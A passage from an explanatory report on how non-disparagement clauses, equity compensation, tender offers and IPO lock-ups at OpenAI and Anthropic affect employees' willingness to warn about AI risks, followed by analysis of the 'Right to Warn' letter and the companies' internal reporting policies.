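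### What the signatures prove

In his apology of 18 May, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running the company. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

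Four days later Vox published the signatures from the incorporation documents. The last page, dated 10 April 2023, had three signatures, all Altman's. Gizmodo took them to suggest that he had known after all.

The signatures show that the power to cancel vested equity was official policy, adopted at the top of the company. They also make Altman responsible for it, since a chief executive answers for the documents he signs. They do not prove that he read the relevant clauses or remembered them a year later, because executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. They also do not show that he knew how staff were using the clauses. Altman did not sign the letter or the release that departing employees received, and other people sent the emails about deadlines.

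If by "this" he meant the threats employees were receiving, the incorporation documents do not contradict him, but if he meant the provision itself, they make his claim hard to accept, though it could still be true. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without his knowledge, and the company did not directly answer.

The evidence against the other executives is stronger. Kwon and Yoon signed the separation letter, which stated the 60-day condition plainly, and Lightcap signed the release. The letter's main purpose was to tell people what they had to do to keep their equity, so it is difficult to see how someone could sign it without noticing that the equity was at risk. Kwon's message is consistent with this, since he took the blame for how long the provision had lasted and did not claim never to have seen it.

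Altman's statement that OpenAI never clawed back equity may be entirely true. No published account names a person whose vested units the company cancelled. But the statement omits the threat to bar former employees from selling their units, which OpenAI could have carried out without clawing back any equity.

### What OpenAI withdrew

On 22 and 23 May, OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, released former employees who had already signed one, and promised not to cancel vested units. In a message that CNBC saw and Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quotes, OpenAI told former staff that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign to keep their units, though the company had put that condition in writing.

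Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) that the release applied to only "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI excepted mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Employees usually need some bargaining power to get such a promise. OpenAI did not publish a list, but Piper believed that the exception covered Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI executives who now lead Anthropic. If so, the release left out the former employees who had seen the most.

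The wording of the release varied too. Former employees who compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found that OpenAI had told some of them that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement and others that it "is releasing" them from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. (A non-solicitation clause bars people who leave from recruiting former colleagues or taking away customers.) A release is harder to take back than a stated intention. Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR, pointed out that her original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so she could not tell what legal effect an email had.

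OpenAI kept control over tender offers. When asked whether the company would exclude critics, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that the company did not expect this to change. That answer is more reassuring for former employees who joined a competitor than for those who criticised OpenAI. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also stayed in force.

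For a few weeks outsiders could not tell how many people OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and by early June only five had publicly reported their release. It also expressed suspicion that OpenAI had left out some of the most important names. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen former employees she had talked to before the reversal had all since told her they were free. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the release email. Those who had left earlier did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking.

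Her account is better supported, and people had ordinary reasons to keep quiet about their release. Many did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and others had no wish to criticise OpenAI. One former employee, who left when OpenAI was still only a non-profit, noticed that his email lifted the ban on disparagement but not the ban on mentioning it, so he asked for permission to say that he was free. His case also explains why some accounts date the agreements to 2017 and others to 2019. The lifelong promise came first, and OpenAI could tie equity to it only after it had equity to give.

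### A threat that nobody carries out

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never cancelled any vested units. This is weaker than it sounds, because the company would have had no reason to cancel anyone's units if the threat had led every departing employee to sign and stay silent.

Suppose a former employee holds $1.7 million in units and thinks there is only a one in fifty chance that OpenAI would take them all away over a critical article. The expected loss is $34,000, and the article will probably earn them nothing. If the units make up most of their wealth, they will reasonably worry more than they would about a certain loss of $34,000. A lawyer to assess the risk also costs money, and the confidentiality clause made it awkward to ask friends who had been through the same thing.

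Carrying out the threat would have hurt OpenAI. A lawsuit against a former safety researcher would have looked terrible, made the agreement public and given a judge the chance to strike it down. Barnes thought that suing over a reasonable criticism would have been totally against the company's interests. Even so, an employee who expected no lawsuit could not rule out that the company would quietly use one of its several other powers, such as leaving them out of the next tender offer.

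It is unknown how much criticism the clause prevented. Barnes, who signed it, says fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and it had not occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. To the extent the agreement influenced her, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping promises, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought some people might have felt quite constrained while others had never noticed the clause.

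Barnes lists forces that she thinks do more to discourage criticism. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already forbid any criticism based on what a person saw inside the company. Companies can also put informal pressure on critics by collaborating less with their organisations, enforcing rules more strictly, or making life harder for their friends who still work there. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

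As her point about confidentiality implies, the reversal of May 2024 gave former staff back the right to state opinions but no new right to reveal confidential facts. A former employee who knew about a skipped test, for example, was hardly freer to report it in June than in May. The restored right still has some value, because former insiders can tell the public whether published facts ought to worry them.

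### Why outsiders misread the silence

The agreements' secrecy did separate damage. People who know that a company's former staff may not criticise it will read nothing into their silence, but people who don't know will take it as a mild endorsement.

In a hypothetical case, 100 people leave a company, and 50 of them have a serious criticism of it. If they are free to speak, perhaps 30 of the 50 critics will do so. The other 20 critics are among the 70 people who stay silent, so an outsider would be right to think that a silent leaver has a 29 per cent chance of being a critic. If a secret clause persuades all but two of the critics to keep quiet, 98 people are silent and 48 of them, or 49 per cent, are critics. An outsider who doesn't know about the clause will still assume 29 per cent and will think better of the company than the evidence warrants. A public clause with the same terms would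 silence just as many critics but mislead far fewer outsiders.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* expressed most concern about former employees who had moved into government AI institutes, safety evaluation and policy. It argued that nobody could trust people to judge OpenAI while they were under a hidden obligation not to disparage it. Hilton agreed that issuing such agreements so widely was highly inappropriate, but he thought the post had misread a clause against interfering with OpenAI's business relationships as a ban on anything that might lower the company's value. He also doubted that the agreements had changed how these people did their jobs, since officials and evaluators already have good reason not to disparage the companies they deal with.

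Hilton and his critics disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. Hilton wanted evidence that the agreement had influenced a particular person's decisions before anyone accused that person of a breach of trust. His critics replied that such evidence would be almost impossible to find, because the agreement's effect would be something the person did not say. Both are partly right. It would be unfair to presume that a named official held back, but a public body that appoints someone to judge a company should know what that person has promised the company.

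The post proposed a partial remedy called a non-disparagement canary. It was modeled on the notices that technology companies publish saying they have never received a secret government demand for data, and remove if they receive one. Former OpenAI staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the rest stronger evidence that they were not free to. The method depends on most of those who are free to speak taking part, and in the first weeks very few did.

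The agreements' long secrecy also tests the idea that large numbers of employees make secrets hard to keep. If 500 people had each had an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing the exit terms, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 25,000. Yet the threat to equity stayed out of the press for about five years. The signatories did not act independently, because the same contract gave them all the same reason to stay silent. Many current staff did not know about the threat and would find out only on the day they resigned. Insiders eventually exposed the agreements, but it took a public refusal and a reporter to whom others could safely pass their documents.

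### Non-disparagement at other developers

Anthropic had also used such clauses. In the summer of 2024 a critic, citing private information, wrote on LessWrong that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to disparage it or mention the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied publicly in July. He said the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, which offer departing staff extra money in return for certain promises. He said Anthropic had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns.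 McCandlish regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signatories could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence.

Anthropic's practice put much less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI's did, because an employee who turns down severance loses a bonus, while one who refused OpenAI's terms could lose years of pay. But a hidden clause is equally misleading in both cases to outsiders trying to interpret a former employee's silence. In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. This protects warnings about dangerous models more clearly than it protects other criticism, such as of the company's lobbying.

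Much less is known about other developers' exit agreements. Piper wrote in May 2024 that the other leading AI companies had no policy like OpenAI's, which fits what Anthropic later said about equity. One former OpenAI employee who also had a contract with Alphabet, Google's parent company, described his obligation there as a "way more normal and time-bounded" promise not to recruit its staff. That is only one person's contract, and the absence of complaints from elsewhere proves little because the agreements may forbid people to complain about them. Developers could resolve the uncertainty by publishing their standard exit agreements, which should contain no technical secrets.

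## How pay in company shares affects speaking out

OpenAI's May 2024 promise protected shares that employees had already earned, but not unvested shares. Transformer points out that most OpenAI staff work at will and could forfeit lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them, so they may not feel secure enough to speak out.

Shares can discourage a report in two other ways, neither of which requires a gag clause or any intention to silence people. A private company can exclude a critic from its share sales, as OpenAI threatened to do. And if a disclosure puts investors off, it lowers the value of all the employee's shares and of colleagues' shares, even if nobody finds out who made it.

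Whistleblower law mainly addresses dismissal. It might also help an employee whom the company shut out of a share sale, if they could show that the exclusion was a punishment. It offers no remedy for a fall in the share price, because the fall comes from investors reacting to the disclosure.

### What staff hold

Anthropic had to publish figures on its employees' equity before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that at the end of September, options on 1.77 billion shares were outstanding and another 1.03 billion shares were promised as stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average, and a stock unit is a promise of a share once the holder meets certain conditions. At the offer price of $83, the shares covered by both were worth $232.5 billion, or about $44 million for each of Anthropic's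 5,300 employees.

The typical employee probably has far less than the average, which very large holdings pull up. The average also doesn't subtract tax or the cost of exercising the options, which is about $1 million per person for the exercise cost alone. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received 14 million options at $1.30 each when he joined in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, that grant alone would be worth more than $1.1 billion. On the other hand, the average leaves out shares that employees already own outright.

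Employees must stay to receive much of this wealth. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of the stock units vest over four years of service and also required the listing to go ahead. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than two years. About half the value of the options had vested by 30 June, or $50.1 billion out of $98.2 billion at the share price Anthropic then estimated. Losing the job could therefore cost a recent recruit much more than a clawback would.

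OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish comparable totals, but it has made its vesting rules more generous. New staff in the industry usually wait 12 months before any of their equity vests. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. She presumably meant risks in their work, but the change also means that someone who raises an alarm in their third month no longer stands to lose all the equity they have earned so far.

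### How OpenAI treated former staff in share sales

By June 2024 OpenAI had held three tender offers, the first in mid-2021, the second in the spring of 2023, and the third ending in March 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) describes internal documents showing that former employees got worse terms than current ones. OpenAI changed most of those terms later in June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

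| Term | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one person could sell | In at least two offers, $10 million for current staff and $2 million for former staff | The same limit for everyone |
| Order of sale | Former staff usually sold months later | Equal access, but current staff have priority if there are too few buyers |
| Former staff working for competitors | Excluded from the tender offer and left to private deals with approved buyers | The same terms as other former staff |
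| Forced sale | OpenAI could buy out leavers at "fair market value" whenever it chose | OpenAI promised not to enforce the power |

Under the old limits, a former employee who wanted to sell $10 million of equity would have needed about five years, because OpenAI aimed to hold about one tender offer a year. A current employee could have sold the same amount in one offer. OpenAI said it excluded competitors' staff because the law required it to give all sellers in an offer the same information, which had included unannounced dealings with Microsoft. That is a reasonable concern about someone who works for a rival, but it does not explain the lower limit for former employees who had not joined one.

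The power to force a sale worried people partly because they had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when they received them. OpenAI said it had never required anyone to sell for $0. But even a forced sale at a fair price could have cost a critic a lot of money. Investors valued OpenAI at a little over $80 billion at the time and at $852 billion two years later. A critic bought out in 2024 would have missed most of that rise, although the value of each unit grew less than the company's because OpenAI issued new shares.

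OpenAI told CNBC that former staff had been able to sell shares at the same price, but its statement covered only "eligible" people. Its exit papers had made anyone who refused to sign ineligible.

Former staff benefited from the new policy. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that about 400 current and former employees were preparing in December 2024 to sell up to $10 million each in shares to SoftBank. Fortune (2024) noted that the looser rules might even have let Anthropic's Dario Amodei sell any OpenAI shares he still owned.

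Much larger sales followed, including one of $6.6 billion in October 2025. That sale was open only to people who had worked at the company for at least two years, Fortune (2025) reported, so a researcher who resigned in protest after 18 months could not have taken part. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. OpenAI still controls these sales and can change its 2024 policy again.

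### What a stock-market listing changes

Once a company's shares trade publicly, it can no longer stop a critic from selling by excluding them from a company-run sale. Anthropic's staff depended on such sales until the company went public. In April 2026, current and former employees were among those who sold about $4.7 billion of shares in a tender offer at $25.91 each, less than a third of the price at the listing seven months later.

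Employees still cannot sell freely once their company lists. Companies usually require existing holders to agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up. Most of Anthropic's holders agreed to 180 days and its founders to 365, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*. Employees, however, could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its annual results in early 2027, Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports. Further releases from the lock-up for different groups of holders continue until after the second-quarter results for 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

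After the first two opportunities to sell, most staff must use a trading plan, which sets the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. They can set one up only during a five-day window each quarter. Many must then wait 60 days before the first sale, twice the legal minimum for such plans. Companies normally impose this only on senior executives.

These rules apply whether or not an employee has criticised the company, so they are much harder to use as a punishment. But they also usually require someone who discovers a danger to hold their shares while the news comes out, because selling first and disclosing afterwards could lead to a charge of insider trading.

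If a disclosure took 5 per cent off Anthropic's offer price, staff would lose $11.6 billion on paper, an average of $2.2 million each. Colleagues might resent that even if they agreed with the warning. An employee could hardly predict the effect, though, because the share price is volatile. It fell 21 per cent, from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 at the next day's close, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

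Teresa Greenip, who advises Anthropic employees and is cited by Mint, thinks the trading plans could also let executives talk more openly with staff about sensitive matters, since nobody can rush to trade on what they hear. That could make employees better monitors, because they would know more about the whole company.

OpenAI's staff will have to wait for the company to go public. It filed listing papers confidentially in June 2026, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By 1 December, OpenAI was planning to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

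### What a report might cost: an invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An employee has $2 million in vested shares and $3 million unvested, and is thinking of reporting a danger to a regulator. The assumptions are:

- The company has a 40 per cent chance of dismissing the employee for the report, who then loses all the unvested shares.
- If the company has a clawback power, there is a 10 per cent chance that it also cancels the vested shares of someone it has dismissed.
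- If the law provides for reinstatement, a dismissed employee always sues, spends $200,000 on lawyers, and has a 30 per cent chance of recovering the job and the unvested shares.
- If there is a reward, the employee has a 5 per cent chance of receiving $10 million, whether or not the company dismisses them.

The last two columns repeat the calculation with a lower and a higher chance of dismissal.

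| Situation | Calculation | Expected loss | If dismissal is 10% likely | If dismissal is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback threat | 0.4 × ($3m + 0.1 × $2m) | $1.28m | $0.32m | $2.56m |
| No clawback threat | 0.4 × $3m | $1.20m | $0.30m | $2.40m |
| No clawback, legal reinstatement | 0.4 × (0.7 × $3m + $0.2m) | $0.92m | $0.23m | $1.84m |
| The same, with a reward | $0.92m − 0.05 × $10m | $0.42m | A gain of $0.27m | $1.34m |

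The result depends most on the chance of dismissal. Raising it from 10 to 80 per cent multiplies the loss in the first three rows by eight, while removing the clawback threat saves the employee only $80,000. The loss with reinstatement would also fall, from $920,000 to $560,000, if a dismissed employee had a 60 per cent chance of winning in court. With the reward, reporting is profitable on average only if the chance of dismissal is below about 22 per cent. The Securities and Exchange Commission already pays rewards for some tips about breaches of securities law, but none of the assumptions here come from its record.

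As with OpenAI's exit agreements, the average understates how much a clawback threat would worry people. Here the threat adds a 4 per cent chance of losing everything, including $2 million that the employee could otherwise count on.

The actual loss may also be smaller than in the example. A dismissed researcher could join another developer and receive new shares there, if competitors are willing to hire a known whistleblower. Someone who was about to resign would have forfeited the unvested shares anyway.

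It also assumes that the share price stays the same. If the report made the price fall by 10 per cent, the expected loss without a clawback threat would rise by $380,000. The vested shares would lose a tenth of their value whether or not the employee was dismissed, and the unvested shares would lose a tenth of theirs if the employee kept the job. Reporting anonymously would reduce the risk of dismissal but not the loss from the lower share price.

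### Stock options and accounting fraud

Some researchers suspect that companies have used shares to buy employees' silence. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined options granted to ordinary staff at 663 companies. Shareholders had sued these companies in 784 actions for alleged financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The researchers compared these grants with those of a control group and with the same companies' grants in years without a violation.

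From the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, the options that accused companies granted to ordinary staff averaged 2.49 per cent of the companies' shares, compared with 1.62 per cent in the control group. That gap may partly reflect lasting differences between the two groups. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller difference, with companies issuing 14 per cent more options during the periods of alleged misreporting. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options in the violation years were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

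This fits the idea that managers were buying silence, but does not prove it. In a discussion published alongside the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. False accounts can push up a share price, which makes options a cheap way to pay people. A shortage of cash may also have led a company both to hide its losses and to pay staff in options. Fast-growing companies may hand out more options and attract more lawsuits, without any plan to keep employees quiet.

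Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when companies gave ordinary staff more options, they also did more to manage their reported profits, mainly by changing real business activities. They tested two of these explanations, a shortage of cash and an inflated share price, and neither explained the pattern. This gives Call and his colleagues some indirect support, but managing profits is often legal, and the study did not measure whether anyone stayed silent.

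Holderness and colleagues also found a weaker link at companies under closer monitoring. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) suggests that monitors watch financial reporting more closely where ordinary staff receive large grants. Few outsiders could monitor a developer's safety tests in this way.

The 2016 study's sample, like Dyck and colleagues', leaves out frauds that never came to light. If options are very effective at keeping employees quiet, the data could understate their effect.

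The results may also not fully apply to AI developers, which use equity to compete for staff and would offer it even if they had nothing to hide. The link between a report and the share price is also weaker. Accounting fraud usually overstates performance to support the share price, so exposing it tends to lower the price. A report that a developer skipped a safety test might alarm investors or leave them indifferent.

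### When shares make it easier to speak

An employee who has sold $10 million of shares may no longer need the job. Tender offers and listings can therefore make some people freer to speak out, especially early employees whose equity has mostly vested. These sales do less to free recent recruits, who often know the newest models best.

Some employees are willing to give up the money. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers even though he expected to lose his units, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares vested. Others want to donate their shares. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that OpenAI was reopening its donation rounds, paused since 2022, which let staff give equity to charity. Employees who have donated their shares have less to lose if the price falls, though they may still care how much the charity receives.

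Shareholders also have a financial reason to prevent disasters. A 2020 conference paper, *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, presents the argument that stopping a fraud early protects a company's long-term value, so executives who own stock should be more willing to report one. It also cites contrary evidence, including a 2018 finding by Rose, Brink and Norman that unrestricted stock reduces whistleblowing. People with unrestricted stock can sell before the trouble becomes public, but people under a lock-up cannot.

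A lock-up encourages employees to report a danger if they expect it to come to light before they can sell their shares, because they lose little by warning early and may save the company. If they expect it to stay hidden until after they have sold, they profit by keeping quiet. Many of the risks that worry safety researchers are of this second kind, because they concern models that developers have not yet built.

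A shareholder's losses also don't include most of the harm from a disaster. The employee in the example can lose at most $5 million on the shares, however many other people the disaster hurts.

Owning shares also gives staff little control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share belonging to the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most shareholder matters. Other employees also receive a special class of shares, but can vote them only on certain limited matters. Worried employees therefore could not outvote the founders on most matters, even if they all voted together.

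### Possible remedies

Protecting vested shares is the easiest reform, and OpenAI has already promised not to cancel them. A contractual right would be firmer than a promise, and a company that never intended to cancel vested shares would lose nothing by granting it. This would remove the worst outcome for a whistleblower, but most of the expected loss would remain.

Protecting unvested shares would do much more. Anthropic already protects Rao in this way. If the company dismisses him without cause, he receives a year's salary and some additional vesting. If the employee in the example kept half the unvested shares after a dismissal, the expected loss without a clawback threat would fall from $1.2 million to $600,000.

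Deciding what counts as cause for dismissal is difficult. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. She denies the accusation. A right to keep unvested shares would have been worth little to her unless someone independent could settle that dispute. The shares could keep vesting until a court or arbitrator decided, but this would tempt an employee who expected to be fired for poor work to file a weak report first.

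A guaranteed right to join share sales would matter most at companies that remain private. It could turn OpenAI's 2024 policy into a contractual term and extend it to people who left within two years, but it could not guarantee a buyer. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion in September 2026 to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Of these remedies, only this one would reduce employees' exposure to a fall in the share price, because regular sales would let them spread their savings across other investments.

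A legal-defence fund, which pays a whistleblower's lawyers, would be worth only $80,000 on average to the employee in the example if that employee could afford to sue anyway. For an employee who could not, the fund would cut the expected loss from $1.2 million to $840,000 by letting them enforce their right to reinstatement. A fund could help even employees with millions of dollars in private shares, because they may have little cash.

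## The right-to-warn letter and the companies' reporting policies

Daniel Kokotajlo protected only his own right to criticise OpenAI when he refused to sign its exit papers. On 4 June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of AI developers asked that everyone in the industry have a similar right. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also called for anonymous reporting channels and, in some circumstances, protection for staff who reveal confidential information to the public.

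### Who signed, and the gap they described

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Of the seven who signed by name, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously been at Anthropic, still worked for a developer. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the lawyer Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge.

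The signatories argued that developers know a great deal about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, but have to share little of this with governments and none of it with the rest of society. Developers also have a financial interest in avoiding oversight, and the signatories doubted that special forms of corporate governance would change that. Employees could inform governments and the public, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that might be causing the problem.

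The letter's signers thought whistleblower law was little help because it concentrates on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer might learn that a new model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus and that the company plans to release the model anyway. If no law forbids the release, the engineer has no violation to report.

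The Institute for Law and AI describes the same gap in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which it considers the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. The section protects people who report a breach of any law to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a serious public danger that breaks no law. California has since filled part of this gap with SB 53.

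### The four principles

The signatories asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will neither make nor enforce any agreement that forbids "disparagement" or criticism of it over risk-related concerns. It will also not retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will facilitate a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators, and with an appropriate independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
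3. The company will support a culture of open criticism. It will allow current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation of this kind, subject to appropriate protection for trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. If a current or former employee makes confidential information about risks public "after other processes have failed", the company will not retaliate.

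The first principle would have ruled out OpenAI's threat to cancel vested units, and probably its threat to exclude people from share sales, since that would hinder a vested benefit. It would not protect unvested shares.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that anyone reporting a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also accepted that once a company has an adequate process for reporting anonymously to all three recipients named in the second principle, employees should use it before going public. Until then, employees should remain free to go straight to the public.

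This gives companies a reason to build the channel, because they can ask employees to wait only if it exists. A hotline that reaches only the company's own managers would not be enough, even if it worked well.

The signatories did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, or how long an employee must wait before treating it as a failure. An employee could believe the process had failed even if the board had listened carefully to the warning and reasonably disagreed. The treatment of trade secrets is also unclear, because the third principle protects them while the fourth refers to confidential information without mentioning them. On a cautious reading, an employee could reveal that a model had failed a safety test but not how the model worked.

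### Leaks, trust and vague terms

In its reply, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", TIME reported. The company also listed its existing measures, including regular question-and-answer sessions with the board, office hours with company leaders, and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee, whose members included Sam Altman. These measures partly met the second principle, but they gave nobody a way to report concerns to an independent organisation.

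The companies' main objection to protecting whistleblowers has been that staff might expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have made this argument when lobbying against laws with whistleblower protections, according to The Information. Transformer argues that executives are right to fear giving staff "carte blanche" to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. The letter's signatories addressed this concern directly in the third principle, but only indirectly in the fourth, through the condition about unnecessary disclosure.

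Leaks could also damage trust between colleagues. In October 2026, OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissal of three safety researchers, writing that the company's work requires "a high degree of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They were not responding to the letter, but their concern applies to it too. If product teams expect safety researchers to repeat what they hear, they may stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would know less about the risks they are supposed to catch.

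Lessig feared the opposite problem, telling the New York Times that employees are "an important line of safety defense" that would be lost if they could not speak without retribution. Employees learn less when their company fears leaks, and they report less of what they learn if they fear punishment. The letter's preferred order of reporting is a reasonable compromise, because a confidential warning to a board or an expert body damages trust less than a press article does. The objection about leaks is stronger against the letter's rule that employees may go public immediately if their company has no adequate channel.

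"Risk-related" is also vague. The signatories' own examples run from deeper inequality to human extinction, so a complaint about almost any AI product might qualify. They didn't define the term, but other laws suggest how to. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) lists statutes that protect warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a rule. Federal employees are protected from retaliation when they report what they reasonably believe is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Illinois has a similar rule for employees who act in good faith, and another federal statute covers good-faith reports of hazardous safety or security conditions.

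Such a standard would make the fourth principle much easier for a company to accept, but it would exclude some of the warnings the signatories cared about most. For example, a researcher who thinks a training method will eventually produce uncontrollable models is worried about a danger that is substantial but not yet specific. It may be best to keep the broad term for criticism that reveals no secrets, where vagueness does little harm, and to require a substantial and specific danger before protecting someone who publishes confidential information.

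A well-meaning employee may also misjudge what is safe to publish. Suppose 100 people have read a document that would help attackers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that the public ought to see it. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A company finds it harder to hide a danger when more employees see sensitive information, but this kind of mistake also becomes more likely.

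The letter's remedy is the independent organisation, whose experts could tell an employee that a fear is mistaken or that certain details should stay secret. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) already runs a similar service on a small scale, called Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to outside technical experts without revealing confidential information. But an employee who gets no satisfactory answer would still have to decide alone whether to publish. The signatories preferred this to leaving the decision with the company, which has its own reasons to misjudge.

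### What the companies adopted

OpenAI opened its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, two months before the letter. It published its reporting policy that October, after a dispute over whether its confidentiality agreements required staff to ask permission before contacting regulators. OpenAI denied that the agreements had ever required this. OpenAI's three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) directed employees to take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. The company replaced it with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

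Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it explains how people working for the company can report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The October 2024 version of those safety rules let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, and directed complaints about that officer to the board.

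Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed that they have internal reporting policies but had not published them by June 2026, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI risk, that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). This is a weak reason, since every company's policy applies mainly to its own staff, and outsiders want to read it to find out whether those staff can warn them.

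| | OpenAI, October 2024 | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and contractors | Anyone working for OpenAI; former staff where EU law requires it | People working for Anthropic | Unpublished; xAI says employees only |
| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes; OpenAI says it cannot trace the sender | Yes, under the 2024 safety rules | Unpublished |
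| Who investigates | Mainly the legal team | For misconduct, usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security; for AI safety, Compliance reviews with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 rules | Unpublished |
| Access to the board | No evidence of board oversight | Compliance may pass on a safety concern | For complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unpublished |
| Outside recipients | Government agencies | Government agencies and legislators, including Congress | Main subject is reports inside the company | Unpublished |
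| Protection from retaliation | Banned | Banned; follow-up after some misconduct cases | Banned | Unpublished |
| Published usage figures | None | None | None | None |

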